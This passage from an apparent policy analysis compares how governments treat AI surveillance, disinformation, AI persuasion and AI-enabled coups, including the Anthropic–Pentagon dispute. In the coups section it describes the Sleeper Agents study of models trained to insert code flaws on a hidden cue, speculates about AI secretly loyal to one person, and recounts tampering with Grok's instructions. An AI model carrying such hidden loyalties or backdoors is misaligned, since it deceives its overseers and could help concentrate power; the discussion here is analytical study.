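- find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes

A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the data if it is refused. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

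Police face looser conditions when they search recorded footage than when they identify people live. Later searches can still reveal who attended a demonstration, so the distinction matters less to protesters than it does in law. The Act also excludes AI that governments use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. An intelligence agency that scanned the same crowd solely for national security would be outside the Act, although national law and human rights treaties would still apply.

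The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. In its preamble, the countries that negotiated it, including the United States, state that they oppose using AI for repression through arbitrary or unlawful surveillance. Its articles require states to protect privacy and to consider whether some uses need a ban, but they do not ban any particular kind of surveillance. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as they respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

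| Text | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Mass surveillance and social scoring | The meaning of "mass surveillance" | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Live biometric identification by police in public; indiscriminate collection of face images | National security, defence and three police uses | Binding in the EU |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No particular technique; sets general duties on privacy and rights | National security and defence | Binding on states that ratify it |

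The AI Act is the best evidence that states will sometimes limit a tool they want to use. European police wanted live facial recognition, and 27 governments accepted a binding limit on it. But these governments are close partners, with a shared parliament and courts that can enforce the rule, and they kept the uses their security services valued most. States that see each other as threats have accepted no similar limit.

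### "All lawful uses"

In 2026, the US government and the AI company Anthropic publicly disputed the national security exemption. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and hack foreign targets, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

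In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises the emails that followed, in which Anthropic argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

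Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", cutting it off from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic replied that the latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either point, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

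Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it was illegal and that the department had no interest in using AI for it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic objected that the law did not forbid everything it considered mass surveillance. Officials could buy location data on millions of people, have a model analyse it, and truthfully say that no law forbade the purchase. ACLU and CDT's *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026), from two American civil liberties groups, also drew the court's attention to how much data the department and other agencies already collect.

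Anthropic's red line protected only Americans. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the red line would not have protected a German or an Indian whose data an American agency analysed. The company also had no technical means to enforce the red line and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

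In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and she permanently blocked the company's designation as a supply risk, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She found the two threats against Anthropic hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. Officials were also still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

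On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought only its actions mattered. In their view, the department could reasonably fear that the company might alter Claude to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

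In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own work, but other agencies may use it.

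Neither ruling settles whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a supplier cannot expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a fair objection to letting a company make public policy, but it assumes that the law already sets the right limits. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Anthropic but thought a contract was the wrong place to protect privacy. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he blames Congress for leaving Americans dependent on the whims of companies. His solution, a law, is better because it would bind every supplier, including those that accepted the department's terms.

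### Why surveillance ranks below loss of control

None of the intergovernmental texts compared here presents AI surveillance as a risk on par with loss of control. UNESCO's members treated mass surveillance as a matter of rights and proportionality. When governments discussed catastrophic AI risks at Bletchley, they emphasised misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity.

Some researchers rank the dangers the same way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that AI used for mass surveillance and police-state oppression could lead to extreme concentrations of power. But they think humanity could probably survive this, whereas AI systems that permanently disempowered people would plausibly cause extinction. Their ranking is reasonable if the test is human survival, but less convincing if catastrophe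 includes the lasting loss of self-government.

Officials and scientists also describe catastrophe in ways that leave out surveillance. When the United Nations released its panel's preliminary report, Yoshua Bengio warned that AI might cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". An intelligence agency that follows its own country's law fits neither description, however many people it watches. A company cannot measure this danger by testing a model, because a model that can summarise a thousand customer complaints can also summarise a thousand private letters.

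States hack each other and still readily name cyberattacks as a danger, so their own interest in surveillance cannot fully explain their reluctance to rank mass surveillance among the catastrophic risks. Criminals also carry out cyberattacks, but few gangs could watch an entire population for years. Almost no one can do that except governments and companies whose data governments can buy or demand. Calling mass surveillance a catastrophic risk would therefore require states to name themselves as the main source of the danger.

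## Do states mean the same thing by AI disinformation?

Governments readily condemn AI disinformation, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. The United Nations and the European Union object mainly to deceiving the public. China and Russia object mainly to foreign content that weakens a government, even if the content is accurate. Since January 2025 the US government has argued that officials who fight disinformation often censor speech. All of them could condemn a foreign forgery that caused a riot, but they differ most clearly over a forgery that is partly true.

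### One video, two objections

Suppose a government is secretly holding 300 striking workers in a disused factory. A group of exiles knows this but has no pictures, so it uses AI to make a video in which a guard beats a prisoner and a narrator says that 40 workers have died. The exiles invented the beating and the deaths. They post the video from abroad, and two million people in the country watch it.

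Information integrity is the view that the public needs accurate, reliable information and free media, and that false content threatens both. On this view, the exiles did wrong because they made people believe in 40 deaths that never happened. They also gave the government an excuse, because officials who expose the fake can dismiss the real detentions too. The government also did wrong by hiding the detentions, and the best remedy is to let reporters into the factory.

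Information sovereignty is the view that each state may control the information circulating on its territory and that foreign content can be an attack on the state. An official who took this view would object to a video mainly because it came from abroad and turned citizens against their government, and could block it without first working out which parts were true.

If the exiles had smuggled out genuine footage, a supporter of information integrity would defend them, but the official would want to block the video even more urgently. The supporter would object if a friendly foreign government forged a video of contented workers, while the official probably would not.

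### Where the sovereignty view comes from

Russian diplomats promoted this view at the UN long before AI could generate fake videos. McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, traces it to Russian submissions of about 1999, which listed "unauthorized transboundary influence through information" as a threat to states. It then spread through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, through which China, Russia and several Central Asian states cooperate against terrorism, separatism and extremism.

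In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct to the UN. The *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2011) would have states cooperate to curb information that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". The clause does not require the information to be false, so it would cover genuine footage that has these effects as well as forged footage.

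Six governments submitted a revised code in January 2015. McKune's line-by-line comparison shows that they added a pledge not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs "with the aim of undermining their political, economic and social stability". This clause concerns the sender's intentions more than the content. It would protect few dissidents, because exiles who expose an abuse usually want to weaken the government responsible.

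Grigsby (2015), in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*, reports that the United States and many other Western governments largely dismissed the code as an attempt to justify state control of online content. A UN expert group only "noted" the proposal that year. Grigsby thought the sponsors were really addressing developing countries, which wanted the economic benefits of an open internet but feared its disruptive power. They had some reason for fear. In 1953, for example, American and British intelligence planted stories in Iranian newspapers before helping to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh.

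Chinese officials have since applied the same principle to AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation, intervening in other countries' internal affairs". The paragraph containing this passage begins with respect for national sovereignty and also tells suppliers to obey the laws of any country where they offer AI. An American company whose chatbot described the factory accurately would therefore violate the Initiative if local law banned the subject.

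China's domestic rules are binding and more detailed. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) prohibit AI services from producing content that incites subversion, harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability, as well as "fake and harmful information". Accurate content can therefore break the rules too. A company that finds illegal content must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can also take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

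The Chinese rules do require companies to make their training data more truthful, but they cover only services for the public in mainland China. A Chinese company whose model wrote propaganda solely for foreign readers would apparently fall outside them, although the Initiative of the same year opposes that use of AI.

### What the integrity view protects

The United Nations set out the integrity view in its *Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024). It describes a world in which people have full freedom of expression and everyone can get accurate, reliable information, which it says requires independent, free and pluralistic media. It asks states not to spread disinformation at home or abroad and not to shut down the internet. A government that followed this advice could not cut off the internet in the region around the factory to stop people sharing the video.

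Both sides appeal to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression but lets states restrict it for reasons such as national security and public order. The sponsors of the 2015 code quoted mainly the permitted restrictions. The UN principles repeat those grounds but add that restrictions must be exceptional and proportionate and must not stifle expression in practice. The government holding the strikers could cite Article 19 to block the video, and the exiles could cite it to defend their right to report the detentions.

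The UN principles are voluntary, and ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, warns that they could be misused unless there are clear ways to monitor how governments apply them. For example, a government could set up an "information integrity" office that investigates only its critics.

Governments endorsed similar ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in September 2024. In the passage reproduced in *Information Integrity*, a page from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, they promise to teach people to judge what they read online, strengthen independent and public media, and provide access to fact-based information. China can accept these aims in general terms while keeping its own media under Party control.

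Even this agreement was difficult to reach. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal organisation, more than ten states objected to drafts of the Compact under a procedure in which a text passes unless a state objects. Russia also tried at the last minute to add a paragraph to the Pact barring the UN from intervening in states' domestic affairs, with Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria as co-sponsors. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 to set the amendment aside.

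The European Union's category of "harmful manipulation" is closer to the integrity view. It covers AI that uses persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. European officials are therefore concerned with effects on the audience, whereas the sponsors of the code of conduct focused on effects on the state.

European governments have also acted on something like information sovereignty. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned broadcasts by RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets, because it considered them a threat to public order and security. It banned the outlets as a whole rather than particular false stories. Europe differs from China in important ways, since a European court reviewed and upheld the ban and Europeans may criticise it freely. Still, a Chinese diplomat could reasonably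 reply that Europe also treats some foreign content as an attack.

### The American objection

On his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*. It accused the previous administration of suppressing Americans' speech under the pretext of fighting misinformation, and barred officials from restricting speech unconstitutionally. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office in his department that tracked foreign disinformation.

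The American objection has some merit because officials and companies can be wrong about what is false. In early 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the COVID virus, then allowed them again in May as American officials took the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. In the factory case, a government with the power to remove false videos would probably call reports of the detentions false and remove them too.

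But the administration also closed offices that mainly traced disinformation from foreign governments. A Russian intelligence officer posing as an Ohio voter is not an American exercising free speech, and Americans can judge the officer's argument better if they know where it came from.

The dispute with Europe began within weeks. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not let others turn its AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". A few days later, in Munich, he criticised Romania's constitutional court for annulling a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a covert TikTok campaign that officials linked to Russia. He argued that if a modest amount of foreign advertising could destroy a democracy, it had not been very strong.

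In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act. The fine was for misleading verification badges, poor records of advertising and restrictions on researchers' access to data, not for any opinion X had published. Later that month the United States imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. American officials accused them of pressing American platforms to censor, but such bans also punish people for what they have argued in public.

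Trump's officials do judge whether AI is accurate when the government buys it. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. This power is narrower than removing content from the internet, but officials still have to decide what counts as truth and neutrality.

### How well does AI persuade?

AI can now change people's minds better than skilled human persuaders can, at least in written conversation and for a short time. The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders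 included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

The AI models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 8.2 points more than ordinary people. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI model and study what it would have said in their place, but the model still beat them by 4.1 points. In a later experiment, the AI model competed with professional fundraisers for real donations to a children's charity, and its effect on giving was more than three times as large as theirs.

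The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The AI models wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

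These results complicate all three positions. Supporters of information integrity cannot assume that the public will notice falsehoods. Supporters of information sovereignty have to fear accurate facts too, since a foreign chatbot could persuade people just as well with them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. American officials who prefer to answer bad speech with more speech have to consider that whoever has the faster AI model can produce far more speech.

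Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A second request for donations, about four and a half months after the first, showed no lasting effect from either the AI model or the fundraisers.

Reaching people is harder than persuading them. If a campaign got 2% of a country's voters into conversations like those in the experiments, and each moved by the full 12.9 points, average opinion in the country would shift by about a quarter of a point. Months later, the shift would be about 0.04 points. The participants had volunteered and been paid, while most voters would ignore a political message from a stranger. A campaign could have more influence if people talked to its chatbot every day, which these experiments did not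 test.

Evidence from recent elections fits this caution. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK's 2024 general election, and 11 in that year's European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed the results. Two Princeton researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone.

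These counts mostly cover public images and recordings, not private conversations with chatbots, which researchers usually cannot find. The systems of 2024 were also weaker than those in the experiments. A forgery could still matter in a very close race. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, someone released a fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

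The evidence supports concern about AI persuasion but does not yet show that it has destabilised a government. States therefore cannot easily settle the dispute by pointing to the damage, as they might after a pandemic or an attack on a power grid.

### A shared risk or a shared phrase?

The Strategic Foresight Group lists mass persuasion as one of four risks that governments recognise. The factory case is a way to test this. The judgements in the table are inferences from the documents and decisions described above, and individual officials would sometimes disagree with them.

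| What happens | Information integrity | Information sovereignty | US government since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign chatbot tells citizens accurate facts about the detentions | Acceptable | A threat | Acceptable |
| The government's own chatbot tells citizens that nobody is detained | A threat | Acceptable | Objectionable, but no reason for international rules |
| Foreign agents use AI to pose as local witnesses | A threat | A threat | Objectionable, but a low priority |

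Only the last case troubles everyone, so governments mostly share the term "mass persuasion" without agreeing on what it covers. They could sign a declaration against it because each would have a different offender in mind. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned about "hostile forces" using forged recordings and automated accounts. A human rights lawyer might worry about Chen's ministry using the same tools.

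*AI's greatest risk*, an essay in Inquirer by a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that states now compete to define AI risk, each promoting the definition that suits it. This describes disinformation well, but it is less convincing for a danger such as an engineered pathogen, which would kill the same people however states defined it.

### Could states ban impersonation?

States might agree more easily on a rule against impersonation than on one restricting content. The rule would bar governments from secretly posing as another country's citizens, journalists or officials, whether through forged recordings or automated accounts. Nobody would have to decide whether a claim was true or harmed stability, and governments could still broadcast openly to foreigners under their own names.

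The exiles could publish their video under their own names without breaking this rule, although the invented deaths would still be wrong. A foreign intelligence agency would break it by inventing a local eyewitness to post the same video, even though the detentions were real. A government could therefore use the rule to complain about the agency, but not to silence the exiles.

An agreement against disinformation would require several governments to give up something they do. A Reuters investigation in 2024 found that the US military had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to discredit China's COVID vaccine during the pandemic. In 2023, Meta removed more than 7,000 Facebook accounts that it linked to Chinese law enforcement. In 2024, American prosecutors seized 32 web addresses from a Russian campaign that had imitated news outlets such as *The Washington Post*. Each government could condemn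 impersonation in general and deny its own, as it does with hacking.

It would also be hard to prove which government was behind a campaign. A government can hire a private company abroad to run the accounts, and language models remove the clumsy phrasing that used to reveal foreign authors. Investigators can sometimes trace payments or servers, but the American offices that did much of this work have closed. Bondi also limited criminal charges under the US law on foreign agents to conduct that resembles traditional espionage. The United States would therefore struggle to enforce even a rule it supported.

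A badly written rule could hurt dissidents, who often need false names to stay safe. Russia's law on "foreign agents" began in 2012 with organisations that received foreign money, and by 2022 it covered anyone the authorities considered to be under foreign influence. To protect dissidents, an international rule would have to bind only governments and those they pay. China and Russia would probably object that exiles with foreign grants were working for foreign governments.

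The rule would also miss domestic deception. The American political consultant behind the fake presidential robocalls of 2024 needed no foreign help.

States can agree more easily on labels, since China and the EU already require them on some AI-generated content. But covert agents would leave the labels off, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

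An agreement on AI disinformation would be most likely to last if it covered forged orders and statements from national leaders during a military crisis. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The forgery was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it. A convincing recording of an American or Chinese leader ordering an attack could be far more dangerous, because the other side might act before anyone denied it. Washington and Beijing could promise not to forge statements by each other's leaders and use their crisis channel to check suspicious recordings. They would not have to agree about censorship, and the channel would still be useful if someone else made the forgery.

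## Why do governments rarely discuss AI-enabled power concentration together?

Governments often discuss how few countries and companies control AI, but rarely the danger that a president, general or chief executive could use it to seize a country or make themselves impossible to remove. The best explanation is that governments set the agenda, and some of them could use AI this way themselves. That explanation is incomplete, because most governments also have reason to fear a coup.

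### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep collecting taxes and technicians to run the broadcasts, and any of them may refuse.

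In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers hesitated, lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law, and it was lifted after about six hours. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Machines trained to obey the president might have removed the lawmakers.

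Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 people, each has a 1% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The chance that everyone cooperates is about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, the chance would be about 82%. These figures are only illustrative, because real plots can survive a few refusals and people refuse more readily when they see others refuse. But a plotter who needs fewer people has a better chance of succeeding.

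AI could concentrate power even if nobody planned a coup at the start. To save money, an army might replace soldiers with drones and a ministry might replace clerks with AI agents. A later leader could then inherit a state in which very few people are able to refuse orders.

AI systems could also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. An engineer could train a model to behave normally until a particular situation arose, and if that model helped to build its successors, it might pass its loyalty on to them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. However, sabotaging code on a cue is far simpler than serving a politician's interests for years.

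A cruder form of tampering occurred in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the answers were strange, but they might have missed a subtler change.

A few people could also gain exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt the development of AI that far surpasses people, estimate that perhaps one to ten individuals would control the first such system. They give no calculation, but few people at an AI company have access to its best unreleased model. Safety measures can narrow access further. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners, it kept a hacking tool from criminals but also gave a small group an ability that nobody else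 had.

The argument that AI could help a small group seize power is weakest on physical force. AI agents can break into computers, but no army has enough robots to hold a capital city against a hostile crowd. The group's opponents would probably have AI too, unless the group were far ahead. The danger therefore depends on future machines and on how widely people share them.

### States and companies as suspects

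In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, considered its proposed remedies more valuable than its warnings.

Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other undemocratic governments with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him as the head of one. These companies run the data centres, know the models best and reach millions of people every day, but they lack a state's legitimacy and armed forces.

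Ranking China first suits his company, which sells to the American government and supports limits on chip exports. His warning about companies runs against his interests, so it deserves more weight. He wants democracies to keep advanced chips from China, limit their own use of AI against their citizens, and watch AI companies closely. Diplomats could hardly base a joint text on his essay, because China would have to endorse a document that named its ruling party as the main threat.

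### What governments have said together

Governments have mentioned concentration of power many times, usually meaning economic power. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, they agreed that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires tackling "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a statement whose aims included avoiding market concentration. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

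The General Assembly has come no closer to addressing AI-enabled power concentration. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution that asked states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. In July 2024 it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A leader who used AI to spy on judges would violate the American resolution, but neither resolution covers the use of AI to stay in office.

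In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Geneva dialogue on AI governance and set its topics, which according to the United Nations include human rights, accountability and "robust human oversight". But the Assembly limited both the dialogue and the scientific panel to non-military matters. Delegates therefore could not properly discuss a coup in which the plotter replaces reluctant soldiers with machines, even though this would remove a form of human oversight.

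The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6–7 July 2026. Brookings describes it as the first international AI forum that seated all 193 UN members alongside companies and civil society. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

Speakers at the Global Dialogue did raise the issue of power concentration. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed "the concentration of AI power" among the panel's main findings, and that Yoshua Bengio said concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests were largely dictating AI's speed and direction. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, a co-chair of the safety session spoke of "extraordinary concentration". She said that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable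 models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that civil society groups had for years raised the issue of power concentration among a few technology conglomerates. In their joint account, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, the groups also drew attention to unequal power over AI capabilities.

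The governments' co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI can help development if countries build the capacity to use it as well as getting access
- gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop and govern AI
- everyone must respect human rights, and protect children in particular
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone

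None of the four is about a person or government using AI to seize or keep political power. The co-chairs were looking for points that nearly everyone accepted, so some delegates may have raised the subject but it was left out. According to IISD, Guterres's own priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. A red line could cover the use of AI in a coup if someone proposed one.

The United Nations scientific panel treated the economic and political problems separately. It warned that dominant firms could overcharge their customers, and that AI might move income from workers to the owners of capital in a few countries. Under the heading "Political power concentration", it wrote that concentrated AI capacity, if deployed without legal safeguards, raises concerns about democracy, human rights and accountability. The delegates in Geneva had therefore come to discuss a report that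 raised the political danger.

European governments have gone further in smaller groups. The EU's Code of Practice mentions concentration of power as a further example of a risk to society, though it is not one of the four risks that companies must always assess. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a clearer exception because it requires states that ratify it to take measures to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of the courts. A president who used AI to rule without parliament could violate this duty, but could cite the convention's national security exemption as a defence.

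The countries that negotiated the convention were mostly democracies, and neither China nor Russia took part. Governments can therefore discuss the danger together when they broadly agree about how a country should choose its rulers, but they avoid the subject in forums where they disagree.

### Each side fears someone else's monopoly

In those wider forums, governments usually treat power concentration as a question about rival countries rather than about rulers. The United States, for example, wants to stay ahead of China. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and American officials restrict chip exports partly to achieve it. They see Chinese leadership in AI as the danger, while a Chinese official could reasonably describe the American goal as power concentration.

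China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes technological monopolies and exclusive blocs that hold back other countries. In July 2025 China's premier warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. His complaint has some basis, since one American company designs most advanced AI chips and the US government decides who may buy them. But it does not cover the Communist Party, which has no lawful competitor for power in China.

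Many developing countries fear depending on foreign AI. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that most of them lack the means to build, govern and benefit from AI, and that they risk relying on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. Richer countries share part of this worry. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a widening gap separating the United States and China from both middle powers and poor countries.

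The United Nations panel says dependence is hard to escape because a single company holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps in the supply chain for advanced chips: ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, and Nvidia in the United States for design. The panel also warns about the "coercive power" of withdrawing computing support. The United States showed a similar power in June 2026, when its order against Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models overnight.

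These concerns are serious, but they are about which country controls AI and have little to do with who controls it within that country. Reducing dependence on foreign AI can even concentrate power further at home. Suppose a president who worries about foreign models borrows money for a national data centre, puts it under the presidential office and uses it to run the police and tax systems. This would make the country less dependent on Washington or Beijing, but it would also make the president harder to remove.

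Who gets to use the computers therefore matters as much as where they are. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, proposes a global public facility that would give researchers and innovators in developing countries access to computing power, according to CADE. The coalition calls it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. It would spread access beyond governments, though much would depend on who ran its central hub. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's own approach strengthens the concentration its scientists warn about.

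### Testing the explanations

The idea is fairly new, but that only partly explains why governments rarely discuss it together. Davidson and colleagues published their report in April 2025, months after governments had agreed on the Global Digital Compact, and few diplomats could have considered AI-enabled coups before then. But delegates in Geneva did not discuss the idea even though they had the panel's warning about "authoritarian capture". Governments also took up loss of control at Bletchley in 2023, when most of them had only recently begun to think about it.

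The evidence for this risk is also thin. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, and the panel says only that concentration "could enable" authoritarian rule. As with surveillance, companies cannot easily test their models for the danger. Thin evidence is a good reason for scientists to be cautious, but governments named loss of control as a danger in 2023, when the evidence for it was mostly theoretical.

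No neutral body could enforce a rule on AI-enabled power concentration. The United States and China develop nearly all leading general-purpose models, and each can veto action in the UN Security Council. Most other governments could not judge a violation, since, according to the United Nations panel, even many rich countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. But states banned biological weapons without creating inspectors. The lack of an enforcer better explains why there is no binding rule than why governments say so little about the issue.

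The principle of non-interference is a stronger explanation. The UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's jurisdiction, except through Security Council enforcement action. A resolution against leaders who use AI to entrench themselves would involve members judging one another's constitutions, which many would refuse to do. In 2024 Russia proposed an amendment restating the principle in the Pact for the Future, but the General Assembly set it aside.

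African governments have agreed to judge one another, although many guard their sovereignty closely. Since 2000 they have condemned unconstitutional changes of government, and the African Union has suspended several members after coups, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Its 2007 charter on democracy also covers leaders who change a constitution to avoid losing power. But the union has acted much more readily against soldiers who overthrew presidents than against presidents who extended their own terms.

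This record supports the view that governments avoid the subject because they could be the culprits, since they condemn takeovers that would remove them but tolerate those that would keep them in office. Self-interest does not always prevent agreement. States adopted a convention against torture in 1984, although torturers usually work for governments. But campaigners had pressed for that convention for years and had victims who could testify, whereas there are no victims of an AI-enabled coup yet.

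If governments are only protecting themselves, however, they should be keen to ban AI-enabled coups by their own generals or by foreign companies. They have not done so at the UN. They may worry that others would stretch such a rule to cover incumbents, or they may not want to discuss in public whether their armies are loyal. A proposal that covered only coups against sitting governments would help to distinguish between these explanations. If governments welcomed it but rejected a version that also covered leaders who overstay their terms, the case that they are protecting themselves would be much stronger.

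Companies also influence which risks governments discuss. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes a discussion in which participants objected that the leading AI companies shape the debate about which risks are acceptable and how to manage them. Companies test whether their models help with weapons and hacking, so officials can easily ask about those dangers. Companies have less reason to develop tests of whether their own chief executives have too much power.

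### Rules that name no regime

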